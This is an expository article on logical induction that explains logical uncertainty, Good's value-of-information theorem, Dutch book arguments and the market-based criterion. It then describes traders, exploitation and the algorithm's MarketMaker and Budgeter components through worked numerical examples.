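# Logical induction as a model of beliefs that improve with computation

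## Why a perfect Bayesian gains nothing by thinking

Logical induction is a theory of how a reasoner with limited computing power can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and improve those probabilities by computing for longer. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016), which introduced the theory, treats the reasoner's probabilities as market prices and requires that no quickly computable trading strategy can make unlimited money.

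Logical induction addresses a gap in the standard Bayesian account of rational belief. A Bayesian reasoner holds beliefs as degrees of confidence from 0 to 1 that obey the laws of probability, and revises them by Bayes' theorem when new observations come in. This works well for uncertainty about the physical world but badly for mathematics, where people often have a good deal of evidence for a conjecture before anyone proves it. For instance, the twin prime conjecture holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by exactly 2. In 2014 Yitang Zhang published a proof that infinitely many pairs lie within some fixed distance of each other, and Garrabrant and colleagues recall that this tempted them to put more trust in the conjecture. Partial theorems and long calculations should surely raise one's confidence in a conjecture, but the laws of probability themselves prevent Bayes' theorem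 from determining by how much.

### Coins and digits of pi

Garrabrant and colleagues begin with a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. Suppose someone knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what will appear on the output wire. If the input depends on a coin toss the person did not see, thinking will not reveal the output, and somebody has to look at the coin. This is empirical uncertainty. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, the person already has everything needed to find the answer and lacks only the time to run the calculation. This is logical uncertainty, which computation alone could settle.

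Most real problems mix the two, and logical uncertainty turns up well outside number theory. In *Math for AI Safety*, Levine (2026) discusses programs that read each other's source code before deciding whether to cooperate. One program's code may determine what it will do, but the other may have to act before proving anything about its behaviour.

Stating the problem exactly requires some logic. Logicians write mathematical claims as sentences of a formal language, in which every symbol has a fixed use. A formal proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a computer can check it line by line. Peano arithmetic is the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers. It covers addition, multiplication and proof by induction, and it can express claims about what a given computer program will output. For every digit of pi, there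 is a proof in Peano arithmetic of what that digit is, though the proof may be enormously long and perhaps nobody has written it down.

### Omniscience in three lines

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* gives three axioms of probability: no probability is below 0; every logical truth has probability 1; and if two sentences are logically incompatible, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. Now suppose that A implies B.

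1. A and not-B cannot both be true, so P(A or not-B) = P(A) + P(not-B).
2. B and not-B are incompatible and one of them must hold, so P(not-B) = 1 − P(B).
3. No probability exceeds 1, so P(A) + 1 − P(B) ≤ 1, which is to say P(A) ≤ P(B).

Let B be the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7", and suppose that it is true. Garrabrant and colleagues observe that 1+1=2 then implies B, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2. In logic, A implies B when B cannot be false while A is true, and given the axioms of arithmetic, a true claim about a digit cannot be false. A more intuitive choice for A is the conjunction of the axioms used to prove B. A perfect Bayesian who is certain of those axioms must also be certain of the digit.

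A sensible person who has not done the calculation gives each of the ten possible digits a probability of 10 percent. These probabilities add up to 1, but they break the laws of probability, which require a probability of 1 for the true digit and 0 for the other nine.

Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience: the reasoner already knows every logical consequence of what it believes. A Bayesian cannot drop this assumption because, as Eells points out in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, it is contained in the axioms themselves, which refer to logical truth and logical incompatibility whether or not anyone has noticed them.

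### What free evidence is worth

In the decision theory that the statistician Leonard Savage published in 1954, an agent's beliefs affect its choices through expected utility. The agent chooses among acts without knowing the true state of the world. Each act has a utility in each state, a number for how good the result would be. The act's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities the agent assigns to the states, and a rational agent picks the act with the highest expected utility.

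A walker thinks rain is 40 percent likely and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. Without it, a dry walk has utility 10 and a rainy one 0. With it, a dry walk has utility 8, because the umbrella is a nuisance to carry, and a rainy one 6. Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2, and leaving it at home has 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the walker carries it.

Suppose the walker can first consult a free forecast that predicts rain on 80 percent of rainy days and 20 percent of dry ones. Each act's expected utility splits into a part from days when the forecast is rain and a part from days when it is dry. For instance, the entry 2.88 is 0.4 × 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 0.2 × 8.

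| | Forecast of rain | Forecast of dry weather | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 2.88 | 4.32 | 7.20 |
| Leave it at home | 1.20 | 4.80 | 6.00 |

A walker who decides now has to choose a whole row, and the better row gives 7.20. Waiting for the forecast lets the walker choose the better entry in each column, which gives 2.88 + 4.80 = 7.68, so the forecast is worth 0.48.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that the comparison can never go the other way. For any acts j and any possible outcomes k of an observation, with f(j,k) for the entries of such a table,

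Σₖ maxⱼ f(j,k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j,k).

The left side is the value of learning first, and the right side is the value of acting at once. The inequality holds because a row of the table has one entry in each column, and no entry is larger than the best in its column. The gain from learning is strictly positive unless one act is best whatever the outcome. A forecast that is right only 55 percent of the time would move the walker's probability of rain from 40 percent to about 45 or 35 percent. Carrying the umbrella is better whenever rain is more than 25 percent likely, so the walker would carry it in either case and the forecast has no value.

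Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, reconstructs Good's proof and traces the idea back to an unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Good, Ramsey and Hosiasson all wanted to explain why people should prefer a probability that rests on more evidence to one that rests on less. The theorem assumes that the observation costs nothing, that it does not change the events on which the acts depend, and that the agent revises its beliefs by Bayes' rule. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, regards it as plainly false that, without qualification, an informed decision is always at least as good as an uninformed one.

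### The same table for a calculation

Suppose someone offers 10 dollars for correctly saying whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and a computer that can calculate the digit is free to use. For an ordinary person who thinks even and odd are equally likely, guessing has an expected value of 5 dollars, and computing first has one of 10 dollars. The calculation is therefore worth 5 dollars, and any theory of rational choice should give that value.

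For a logically omniscient agent, the table has one column for "the computer prints *even*" and one for "the computer prints *odd*". One of these outcomes is a theorem of arithmetic and has probability 1. The other contradicts arithmetic and has probability 0, so every entry in its column is 0 and the remaining column repeats the row totals. Picking the best entry in each column is then the same as picking the best row. The value of the calculation is therefore exactly zero for any stakes, any set of acts and any computation whose program and input the agent knows. In terms of Bayes' rule, conditioning on something that already has probability 1 changes no other probability.

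Good counted consulting one's own records as a kind of observation, and concluded that it is worth going through them as long as doing so uses no resources. A calculation resembles such a search in that neither brings in anything new from outside. But in Good's argument, the search has positive value only if the agent is not already certain what the records contain. An omniscient agent is already certain of the result of any calculation, so it gains nothing by calculating.

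Real computation also takes time and electricity, so an omniscient agent should not run any calculation for its own information, even if it costs only one cent. This advice doesn't help anyone who isn't omniscient. Good's theorem also doesn't cover the ordinary person who valued the calculation at 5 dollars, because assigning probability one half to both "even" and "odd" already violates the axioms his proof starts from. Deciding whether a limited reasoner should wait and think therefore requires a separate argument.

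### The bookie who has done the arithmetic

One could drop or weaken the axioms. The best-known defence of them is the Dutch book argument, which goes back to Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. In this argument, a degree of belief is treated as a price. Someone who is 60 percent sure of a claim should be willing to buy or sell, for 60 cents, a ticket that pays 1 dollar if the claim is true. A Dutch book is a set of bets, each acceptable to the person at those prices, that together lose the person money whatever happens.

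Suppose someone is 60 percent sure that it will rain all day but only 50 percent sure that it will rain at noon. A bookie sells them a ticket on "all day" for 60 cents and buys a ticket on "noon" from them for 50 cents, where each ticket pays a dollar if its event happens. The person is now 10 cents down. If it rains all day, both tickets pay and the payments cancel. If it rains at noon but not all day, the person owes another dollar. If it is dry at noon, neither ticket pays. The person loses money in every case because their probabilities violate the rule that P(A) ≤ P(B) when A implies B. Prices that obey the probability axioms do not allow a guaranteed loss of this kind.

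Eells stresses that the bookie needs no more knowledge of matters of fact than the victim has, because logical and mathematical skill is enough to detect the inconsistency and construct the bets. The loss therefore seems to expose a fault in the person's reasoning, whereas a loss to a bookie with inside information would be only bad luck. But the same feature makes the argument too strong. In the earlier example, a person prices each of the ten possible digits at 10 cents. A bookie who has calculated the digit buys the ticket on it for 10 cents and collects a dollar, then sells the person the other nine tickets, all worthless, for 90 cents. The bookie is certain to make $1.80, using only arithmetic. Garrabrant and colleagues, citing Eells, conclude more generally that a bookie who knows a single logical fact the reasoner does not can run a Dutch book. Only an omniscient reasoner is safe from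 every possible bookie, and it is hard to see why losing to one who has spent longer calculating the digits of pi should count as irrational.

### Early calls for a remedy

Philosophers and statisticians saw the difficulty long before 2016. Good discussed it in 1950 and proposed a weaker form of consistency that a limited reasoner could meet. In 1967 Savage asked for an extension of probability theory that accounted for the effort of thinking.

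The difficulty also arises in the history of science, which is how Eells came to it. Long before general relativity, astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory does not explain. When general relativity turned out to yield the right figure, physicists took this as strong support for it. But a fact already known has probability 1, so conditioning on it cannot raise anyone's confidence in anything. A natural reply, which Eells thinks is sound in outline, is that the new evidence was the discovery that the theory implies the known drift. A logically omniscient reasoner could never have made that discovery, since it would have known of the implication as soon as it understood the theory.

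Philosophers who tried to work this out in detail had trouble deciding how much logic to expect of a reasoner. In 1983, Daniel Garber required certainty about every tautology, meaning every sentence that is true because of how it combines simpler sentences with "and", "or" and "not", but allowed uncertainty about other logical truths. Eells objected that some tautologies are too long for anyone to recognise, while the requirement leaves out "everything that is F is F", which anyone can see is true but which is not a tautology in this sense.

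Ian Hacking had gone further in 1967. He applied the axioms only to what a person actually knows, and he allowed that someone may know p and know that p implies q without knowing q, because they have never put the two together. In his Dutch book argument, he therefore considered only bookies who know no more than the person does. Eells thought this much too lenient, because anyone unaware of an inconsistency in their own beliefs would then count as rational. He suggested that which logical facts a rational person must recognise should depend on how complex those facts are, but he left others to construct a measure of complexity.

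Garrabrant and colleagues point to a further gap. Suppose a theory lifts the constraint P(A) ≤ P(B) until somebody has proved that A implies B. The theory still needs a way to assign probabilities before then, when the implication is only suspected, and nearly all the interesting cases are of this kind.

Their own proposal limits the bookie's computing time. A program runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes on a problem of size n stays below some fixed polynomial in n, such as n³. At n = 100, n³ allows a million steps, whereas a program that needs 2ⁿ steps would take about 10³⁰. Computer scientists use polynomial time as a rough boundary for what is feasible, though n⁵⁰ also qualifies. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call a sequence efficiently computable when some program produces its nth item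 in time polynomial in n. A polynomial-time bookie may still know a theorem that the reasoner lacks and win some money with it, but the 2016 criterion, which recasts the bookie as a trader in a market for sentences, rules out one who can keep winning without limit while risking only a finite amount.

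## Prices, traders and the rule that no efficient trader can exploit the market

The market that replaces the bookie runs forever. Each day, one program posts a price for every mathematical sentence, other programs place orders at those prices, and a slow theorem prover publishes what it has proved so far.

### The daily price table

Each sentence has its own share, which is worth 1 dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every sentence's share, and this price represents the sentence's probability on that day. A price of 75 cents, for example, represents a probability of 75 percent. Pₙ(φ) is the price of the sentence φ on day n. A market is any computable sequence P₁, P₂, P₃, … in which each Pₙ gives every sentence a price that is a fraction from 0 to 1.

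The table of prices holds only the beliefs a reasoner has reached by day n, not everything it could work out. Most people know that 1+1 is even, but they have to stop and count when shown a long row of ones joined by plus signs. A reasoner who notices that an even number of ones always gives an even sum can then program a computer to fill in as many of the cells for such sums as time allows.

The definition of a market puts no other condition on the prices. A table with 50 cents in every cell qualifies, and so does one with both φ and not-φ at 90 cents. The standard for judging one table better than another has to come from the trading.

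### What the theorem prover publishes

Information about which sentences are true enters the market through a deductive process, a slow procedure that publishes a growing list of proved sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues compare it to a community of mathematicians who submit machine-checked proofs to an official database. If Dₙ is the list on day n, then

D₁ ⊆ D₂ ⊆ D₃ ⊆ …

which means that each day's list contains the whole of the previous one. Every list is finite. In the standard example, Dₙ contains all theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most n characters, so every theorem appears sooner or later, but one whose shortest proof runs to a billion characters appears only on day one billion.

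The lists do not include the meanings of the sentences. If one numbers the basic sentences of arithmetic, the program that sets the prices receives only messages such as "number 92305 or number 19666 is true".

### Valuing a share that may never pay

The obvious rule, which pays a dollar for a share on the day the deductive process publishes its sentence, fails for undecidable sentences, those that Peano arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove. Kurt Gödel proved that such sentences exist if Peano arithmetic is consistent. If G is one of them, neither a share of G nor a share of not-G ever pays, so the right price for each is zero, even though one of the two sentences must be true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, observe that paying on proof creates a market in whether a sentence is provable, and that its prices would break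 the law that the probabilities of G and not-G add up to 1.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's shares in every plausible world. A world W assigns 1 (true) or 0 (false) to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it obeys Boolean logic (the rules for "and", "or" and "not") and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. PC(Dₙ), short for "propositionally consistent", is the set of worlds that are plausible on day n.

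In every plausible world, exactly one of G and not-G is true. A share of each is therefore worth exactly a dollar in total, even though there will never be a proof of which share is worth the dollar. If the two prices add up to 60 cents, a trader who buys both shares gains 40 cents.

Plausible worlds have to obey only Boolean logic, which treats a sentence such as "some number has property F" as a single unit and ignores its contents. On day 1, one plausible world may make 1+1=2 false, and another may give 3 property F although no number has it. A world is ruled out only when the deductive process publishes a sentence that is false in it. A stronger requirement would be hard to apply, because a limited reasoner cannot tell which worlds contain a contradiction that only a long proof would expose. Boolean logic needs only a finite check of the sentences a trader holds.

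Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count this as a limitation, since the link between "3 has property F" and "some number has property F" is not built into the valuation. The objection weakens somewhat over time, because each particular link of this kind is a theorem of logic, so the deductive process eventually publishes it and rules out the worlds that violate it. Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the market assumes the axioms behind the deductive process and so gives no reason to trust them.

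One proposal uses shares that work like moves in a game. The owner of a share in "some number has property F" may choose any finite list of numbers and swap the share for one in "a number on this list has property F". For a share in "every number has property F", the opponent chooses the list. Every bet then reduces to a finite calculation. An acknowledged drawback is that traders no longer have an incentive to bid the price of a complicated sentence up to the probability they assign it.

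### Orders that depend on the price

A trader is a program that issues orders every day. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a trader with a basic grasp of arithmetic and some doubts about Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 shares | $3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 shares | −$0.15 |
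| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 share | −$0.98 |
| Total | | | $2.47 |

A trader may sell shares it does not own, receiving the price at once and owing a dollar per share if the sentence is true. Once the deductive process has settled the arithmetic, the four shares of 1+1=2 are worth 4 dollars and the trader owes nothing on the three shares it sold. It has gained $1.53 if Goldbach's conjecture is false and $0.53 if it is true.

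Any trade has a net value of zero at the prices of the day it is made, because the trader pays what the shares cost. The trader gains or loses only when later theorems narrow down the plausible worlds.

Fixed orders of this kind would be too crude, since a good trader buys more when a price is further off. On day n, a trader therefore submits a trading strategy, which is a list of sentences with a formula beside each one. The formula works out how many shares to buy from the prices posted up to and including day n, and a negative result means a sale. With ξ₁, …, ξₖ for the formulas, a strategy has the form

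Tₙ = ξ₁·(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ·(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Each bracket stands for one share bought at today's price. The formulas that set the number of shares must be what Garrabrant and colleagues call expressible features. They may combine fractions and past and present prices by adding, multiplying, taking the larger of two numbers, and dividing 1 by any quantity that is at least 1. For example, max(0, P₆(φ) − P₇(ψ)) orders 0.3 shares if φ cost 50 cents on day 6 and ψ costs 20 cents on day 7, and none if ψ costs more on day 7 than φ did on day 6.

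With such formulas, a trader can profit without interpreting the sentences it trades. Suppose φ costs 40 cents and not-not-φ costs 46 cents. One strategy buys shares of the cheaper sentence and sells the same number of shares of the more expensive one, setting that number equal to the price gap in dollars, here 0.06. The trade brings in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036 dollars. The sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the two positions cancel and the trader keeps the money. The trader repeats this every day that the gap remains.

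A trader is a sequence of strategies T₁, T₂, T₃, …, one for each day. It is efficiently computable if some program writes out Tₙ in time polynomial in n, so a trader may compute for longer each day. The program has to finish writing Tₙ before the market posts that day's prices, and the formulas in Tₙ then determine the trades from those prices. A trader may spend or owe any amount, and the definition of exploitation deals with reckless traders.

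### Unlimited gains at limited risk

A trader's net worth in a world W is the cash it has received minus the cash it has paid, plus a dollar for each share it owns in a sentence true in W, minus a dollar for each such share that it has sold. After n days this is W(T₁ + … + Tₙ). A trader exploits the market if the set of values

{ W(T₁ + … + Tₙ) : n = 1, 2, 3, … and W in PC(Dₙ) }

has a lower bound but no upper bound. The set collects every net worth that was plausible on any day. The lower bound means that the trader never risked more than some fixed sum, and the missing upper bound means that its plausible net worth eventually passes any figure one cares to name.

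Suppose a market prices 1+1=2 at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process publishes 1+1=2 on day 10.

| Day | Paid so far | Net worth if 1+1=2 is false | Net worth if 1+1=2 is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | $0.50 |
| 9 | $4.50 | −$4.50 | $4.50 |
| 10 | $5.00 | no longer plausible | $5.00 |
| 1,000 | $500 | no longer plausible | $500 |

The lowest plausible net worth on any day is −$4.50, and the highest grows by 50 cents a day without end, so the trader exploits the market. A later publication date would increase the possible loss but leave it finite.

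This trader's total profit is limited if the price rises fast enough. If the price of 1+1=2 runs 50 cents, 75 cents, 87.5 cents and so on, halving its distance from a dollar each day, the daily gains are 0.50 + 0.25 + 0.125 + … and never add up to more than a dollar, even though the price is wrong every day. If the price approaches a dollar too slowly, the profit is unlimited. With a shortfall of 1/n dollars on day n, the gains are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, a sum that eventually exceeds any number.

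In Garrabrant and colleagues' other example, no share ever pays out. Sentences A and B are undecidable, but "A or B" is provable. A trader buys 10 shares of A at 20 cents each and 10 shares of B at 30 cents each, for a total of 5 dollars.

| World | Value of the shares | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | $20 | $15 |
| only A true | $10 | $5 |
| only B true | $10 | $5 |
| neither true | $0 | −$5 |

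When the deductive process publishes "A or B", the bottom row is no longer plausible, and the trader is at least 5 dollars ahead in every remaining world. If the market keeps offering the same prices and the trader keeps buying, the guaranteed gain grows by at least 5 dollars a day. The trader exploits the market even though the deductive process will never publish either A or B individually. If shares paid out only when their sentences were proved, all of these shares would be worthless.

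A trader can exploit the market without a guaranteed gain. Suppose the price of an undecidable sentence G starts at 50 cents and halves every day. A trader who buys one share a day spends less than a dollar in total. Because G is undecidable, a world in which G is true always remains plausible, and in that world the trader's net worth after n days is more than n − 1 dollars. This meets the definition of exploitation, although no proof will ever confirm the profit.

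A market satisfies the logical induction criterion, relative to a deductive process, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor. They prove that a computable one exists for every deductive process, even though its prices must prevent exploitation by infinitely many traders at once, and they give an algorithm that computes the prices.

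### Why orders must respond continuously

A trader's formulas use the same day's prices to determine its orders, and the algorithm has to take those orders into account when it chooses the prices. Without some restriction on the formulas, this circular problem may have no solution.

The difficulty arises with a sentence χ (the Greek letter chi), written using a technique of Gödel's, that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents". A trader could buy one share of χ if its price is below 50 cents and sell one otherwise. If the market posts 49 cents, χ is true and the trader has paid 49 cents for a share worth a dollar. If the market posts 50 cents, χ is false and the trader has sold a worthless share for 50 cents. The trader gains at least 50 cents at any price. Given a new sentence of this kind each day, it could bet on one, wait for the deductive process to settle it, and then bet on the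 next, so that it never risked more than a dollar. It would exploit every possible market, so no logical inductor could exist.

The problem is the jump at 50 cents, where the order switches from buying one share to selling one without passing through zero. Expressible features rule out such jumps because every formula built from their allowed operations is continuous, so a small enough change in the prices makes only a small change in the order. A permitted trader can only approximate the jump with a steep slope, such as an order for (0.50 − price)/0.01 shares, limited to between −1 and 1.

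| Price of χ | Order with a jump | Continuous order |
|---|---|---|
| 48 cents | buy 1 | buy 1 |
| 49.5 cents | buy 1 | buy 0.5 |
| 50 cents | sell 1 | none |
| 50.5 cents | sell 1 | sell 0.5 |
| 52 cents | sell 1 | sell 1 |

A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must do neither at some price in between, which here is 50 cents. At exactly 50 cents χ is false, so a trader could profit by selling. But if a trader always sold at 50 cents, the market could post a price a fraction of a cent lower, which would make χ true and turn the sale into a loss. Garrabrant and colleagues interpret continuity as a limit on precision, meaning that a trader can see the prices but cannot react fully to an arbitrarily small difference in them. They argue that something like continuity is strictly necessary for the market to hold accurate beliefs about its own prices.

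The continuity restriction otherwise limits traders little. A strategy of buying whenever a price is below 40 cents becomes one that buys nothing at 40 cents or above, a full share at 39 cents or below, and a proportionate fraction in between. Other methods could also avoid the circular dependence between prices and trades. For example, Garrabrant and colleagues suggest hiding the prices from traders and letting them draw random truth values for each sentence, with the price as the probability of "true".

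### What separates the criterion from a Dutch book

Garrabrant and colleagues present the criterion as a weakened form of the classical rule against Dutch books. The two differ in four respects.

| | Classical Dutch book | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bet | any bookie, with any amount of logical knowledge | programs that write their orders in polynomial time |
| What they may do | offer one finite set of bets | trade every day, with orders that vary continuously with the prices |
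| Which outcomes count | all that are logically possible | those not yet excluded by day n |
| What condemns the prices | a certain loss, however small | losses that can grow without limit while the trader's own risk stays finite |

The limit on traders' computing time would achieve little if exploitation did not also require unlimited gain, because a trader can have facts written into its program. For example, a very short program can buy one share of "the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7" on day 1 and then stop. Nine similar programs can bet on the other digits, and one of the ten will be right without calculating anything. In the same way, some program contains any given finite collection of true sentences. If a single profitable trade counted as exploitation, the market would have to price every provable sentence at a full dollar from the first day, which would amount to logical omniscience.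 But a finite program can contain only finitely many facts, so to keep winning forever it needs a method for finding sentences that the market has mispriced. A market can therefore meet the criterion despite mispricing isolated facts, as long as it doesn't keep missing a pattern that some fast program can detect.

The limit on risk is just as necessary. Suppose one trader buys a share of the undecidable sentence G every day while another sells one. In a world where G is true, the buyer gains 1 minus the price each day. In a world where G is false, the seller gains the price. After n days these gains add up to n dollars, so at least one of them grows without limit whatever prices the market posts. Without the limit on risk, at least one of these traders would therefore count as exploiting any market. With the limit, neither trader exploits a market that holds G at 50 cents, because each could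 lose as much as it could win.

Because the criterion rules out only unlimited gains by traders, the prices on any finite number of days make no difference to whether a market meets it. A market that posted absurd prices for its first million days and then switched to those of a logical inductor would still be a logical inductor. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the prices on any particular day, which is a serious drawback for an agent who has to act on the prices of day 100. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the properties they derive hold only in the limit or in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes.

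### Traders with more or less time

Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial time largely for convenience, and they say the choice is not crucial to the definition. Running one polynomial-time program inside another still takes polynomial time, so proofs can build complicated traders out of simple ones. In slides for a talk on the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues list as one of its lessons that an algorithm can meet a fairly arbitrary set of conditions against exploitation.

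A stricter limit on running time means the market has to resist exploitation by fewer traders. If traders had to finish within a fixed multiple of n steps, or of n², the same method would produce prices with less computation, but those prices could miss any pattern that takes longer than that to detect. Every logical inductor in the original sense also meets these weaker criteria, because a trader that obeys the tighter limit is still a polynomial-time trader.

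Prices are harder to protect from exploitation when traders have more computing time, but some of an ordinary logical inductor's prices meet this stricter standard. *Logical Inductors contain Logical Inductors over other complexity classes* considers traders that may take exponential time, on the order of 2ⁿ steps on day n. Suppose we keep only an ordinary logical inductor's prices for the days numbered 2 to the power 2ⁿ, which are days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on, and relabel them as days 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on. No exponential-time trader can exploit these prices. If one could, a polynomial-time trader could exploit the original market by placing the same orders on the selected days and staying idle on all others, which is impossible. The polynomial-time trader would have enough time to do this because, for example, it can carry out on day 65,536 what an exponential-time trader does on its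 fourth day. The converse does not hold. Prices on the selected days can withstand every exponential-time trader without the full market being a logical inductor, since the days in between could have any prices at all.

If traders had no limit on computing time, any computable market would be exploitable. A trader with enough time can run the market's program, learn the price it will post for χ, and place a fixed order: buy if the price will be below 50 cents, and sell if not. The order does not depend on the posted price, so it is continuous, yet it wins at least 50 cents every time. *The set of logical inductors is not convex* uses a related construction, in which one logical inductor faces traders that have more than polynomial time, enough to compute another inductor's prices, but still have a limit. The same argument shows that, under the ordinary criterion, computing a logical inductor's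 prices for day n must take longer than polynomial time, because otherwise a polynomial-time trader could compute them in advance and exploit them.

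## How the prices can be computed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every deductive process has a logical inductor by giving a program, the logical induction algorithm (LIA), that computes one. One part of LIA, MarketMaker, finds prices at which a given trader can gain almost nothing. Another part, TradingFirm, merges all efficiently computable traders into a single trader, using a routine called Budgeter to cap what each can lose. Each day, LIA uses MarketMaker to set prices against TradingFirm.

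### Prices at which one trader gains nothing

Suppose the market faces only one trader. MarketMaker receives the trader's order for day n as a formula before it sets that day's prices, so it can calculate how the trader would respond to any prices. It looks for prices at which the trader, for each sentence, either makes no trade, buys at $1, or sells at $0. None of these can make a profit, because a share is always worth between $0 and $1.

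To show that such prices exist, Garrabrant and colleagues define an adjustment that raises the price of whatever the trader buys and lowers the price of whatever it sells:

new price = max(0, min(1, old price + shares ordered at the old prices)).

Adding a number of shares to a price is odd, as "Logical Induction" acknowledges, but it serves the purpose. If the adjustment leaves a price unchanged, either the trader's order for that sentence is zero, the price is already 1 and the trader is buying, or the price is already 0 and the trader is selling.

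The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a cube of any finite dimension to itself has a fixed point, meaning a point that the function does not move. The possible prices of k sentences form a k-dimensional cube, and the adjustment is continuous because the trader's formulas are. The argument fails without continuity. For example, the discontinuous order for the self-referential sentence χ moves every price below 50 cents to $1 and every other price to $0, so there is no fixed point.

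For example, suppose the trader combines two programs. One orders 0.9 − price shares of a sentence, and the other orders 0.5 × (0.3 − price). The combined order is 1.05 − 1.5 × price, which is zero at a price of 0.70. At that price, the first program buys 0.2 shares and the second sells 0.2. The price is closer to 0.9 than to 0.3 because the first program's order changes twice as much as the second's for the same change in price.

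Orders can also make the price of one sentence depend on the price of another. If a third program orders the same number of shares of the sentence and its negation, namely 1 minus the sum of their prices, all orders cancel only if the sentence costs 70 cents and its negation 30 cents, although no program trades on the negation alone. *Market Logic I* describes an earlier draft of the theory in which the market maker itself made the two prices sum to a dollar, by paying 20 cents for a fifth of a share of a sentence together with a fifth of a share of its negation. In the published version, the traders make such corrections.

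### Searching for the prices

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a fixed point exists but does not locate it, and repeating the adjustment does not always lead there. With the steep continuous order for χ, the fixed point is 50 cents, but repeatedly adjusting a starting price of 40 cents makes it jump between $1 and $0 forever. A market's prices must also be rational numbers, and the fixed point may not be one. For example, an order for 0.5 − price² shares is zero only at a price of √0.5, which is irrational.

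MarketMaker therefore uses approximate prices. On day n, it may post any fractions that keep the trader's gain from that day's order to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences are true. The limit is 50 cents on day 1, 25 cents on day 2 and so on. Fractions close enough to the fixed point always meet the limit because the gain varies continuously with the prices. MarketMaker goes through a list of all possible price tables, tests each against every combination of truth values for the sentences in the order, and stops at the first that passes.

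Suppose the list takes fractions in the order 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on, and the first two programs repeat their orders every day.

| Day | Gain allowed | Price posted | Largest possible gain at that price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 cents | 1 | 45 cents |
| 2 | 25 cents | 1/2 | 15 cents |
| 3 | 12.5 cents | 2/3 | 1.7 cents |
| 4 | 6.3 cents | 2/3 | 1.7 cents |
| 5 | 3.1 cents | 2/3 | 1.7 cents |
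| 6 | 1.56 cents | 5/7 | 1.53 cents |
| 7 | 0.8 cents | 7/10 | 0 |

From day 7 onwards the price stays at 7/10. The first price is absurd, and it depends entirely on which fractions come first in the list. But the allowed gains ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … never add up to more than a dollar, so the trader cannot exploit a market whose prices MarketMaker sets this way.

### Why traders need budgets

When the trader is a mixture, MarketMaker limits only the combined gain, so one trader in the mixture can still exploit the market. Suppose the deductive process has published the sentence in the example, so a share is worth a dollar. At 70 cents, the buyer pays 14 cents a day for 0.2 shares worth 20 cents, so the buyer gains 6 cents a day and the seller loses 6 cents. If both keep trading this way forever, the mixture gains nothing, but the buyer exploits the market at the seller's expense.

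Budgeter prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a budget of b dollars. It multiplies the trader's order for the day by the smallest value, over all plausible worlds W, of

1 / max(1, loss in W ÷ money left in W).

The loss in W is what the day's order would lose if W were the true world. The money left in W is b plus the trader's net worth in W before the order.

Suppose a trader with a budget of 1 dollar orders 5 shares at 40 cents each. The trader would lose the full 2 dollars if the sentence were false, so Budgeter halves the order. Budgeter runs before the price is set, so it outputs a formula that gives the order size for every possible price.

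| Price | Shares ordered | Cost | Multiplier | Shares after Budgeter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents | 5 | $0.50 | 1 | 5 |
| 20 cents | 5 | $1.00 | 1 | 5 |
| 40 cents | 5 | $2.00 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| 80 cents | 5 | $4.00 | 1/4 | 1.25 |

The multiplier is 1 divided by a quantity that is at least 1. Trading formulas permit only this kind of division, so the result is still a valid trading strategy.

Budgeter checks a trader's budget separately in each possible world, regardless of how much cash the trader holds. Suppose a trader with a budget of $1 has bought one share of A for 60 cents. It will have 40 cents if A is false and $1.40 if A is true. It now orders two shares of not-A at 50 cents each. The order costs $1, which is more than the trader's remaining cash, but Budgeter leaves it unchanged because it loses money only if A is true, and in that case the trader can afford the loss.

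Budgeter also cancels all of a trader's later orders if the trader's original orders would have lost the whole budget in some world that was plausible on an earlier day. The trader that ordered 5 shares at 40 cents put 2 dollars at risk, so with a budget of 1 dollar it never trades again, even if its sentence turns out to be true. With a budget of 3 dollars, it would continue trading without restriction.

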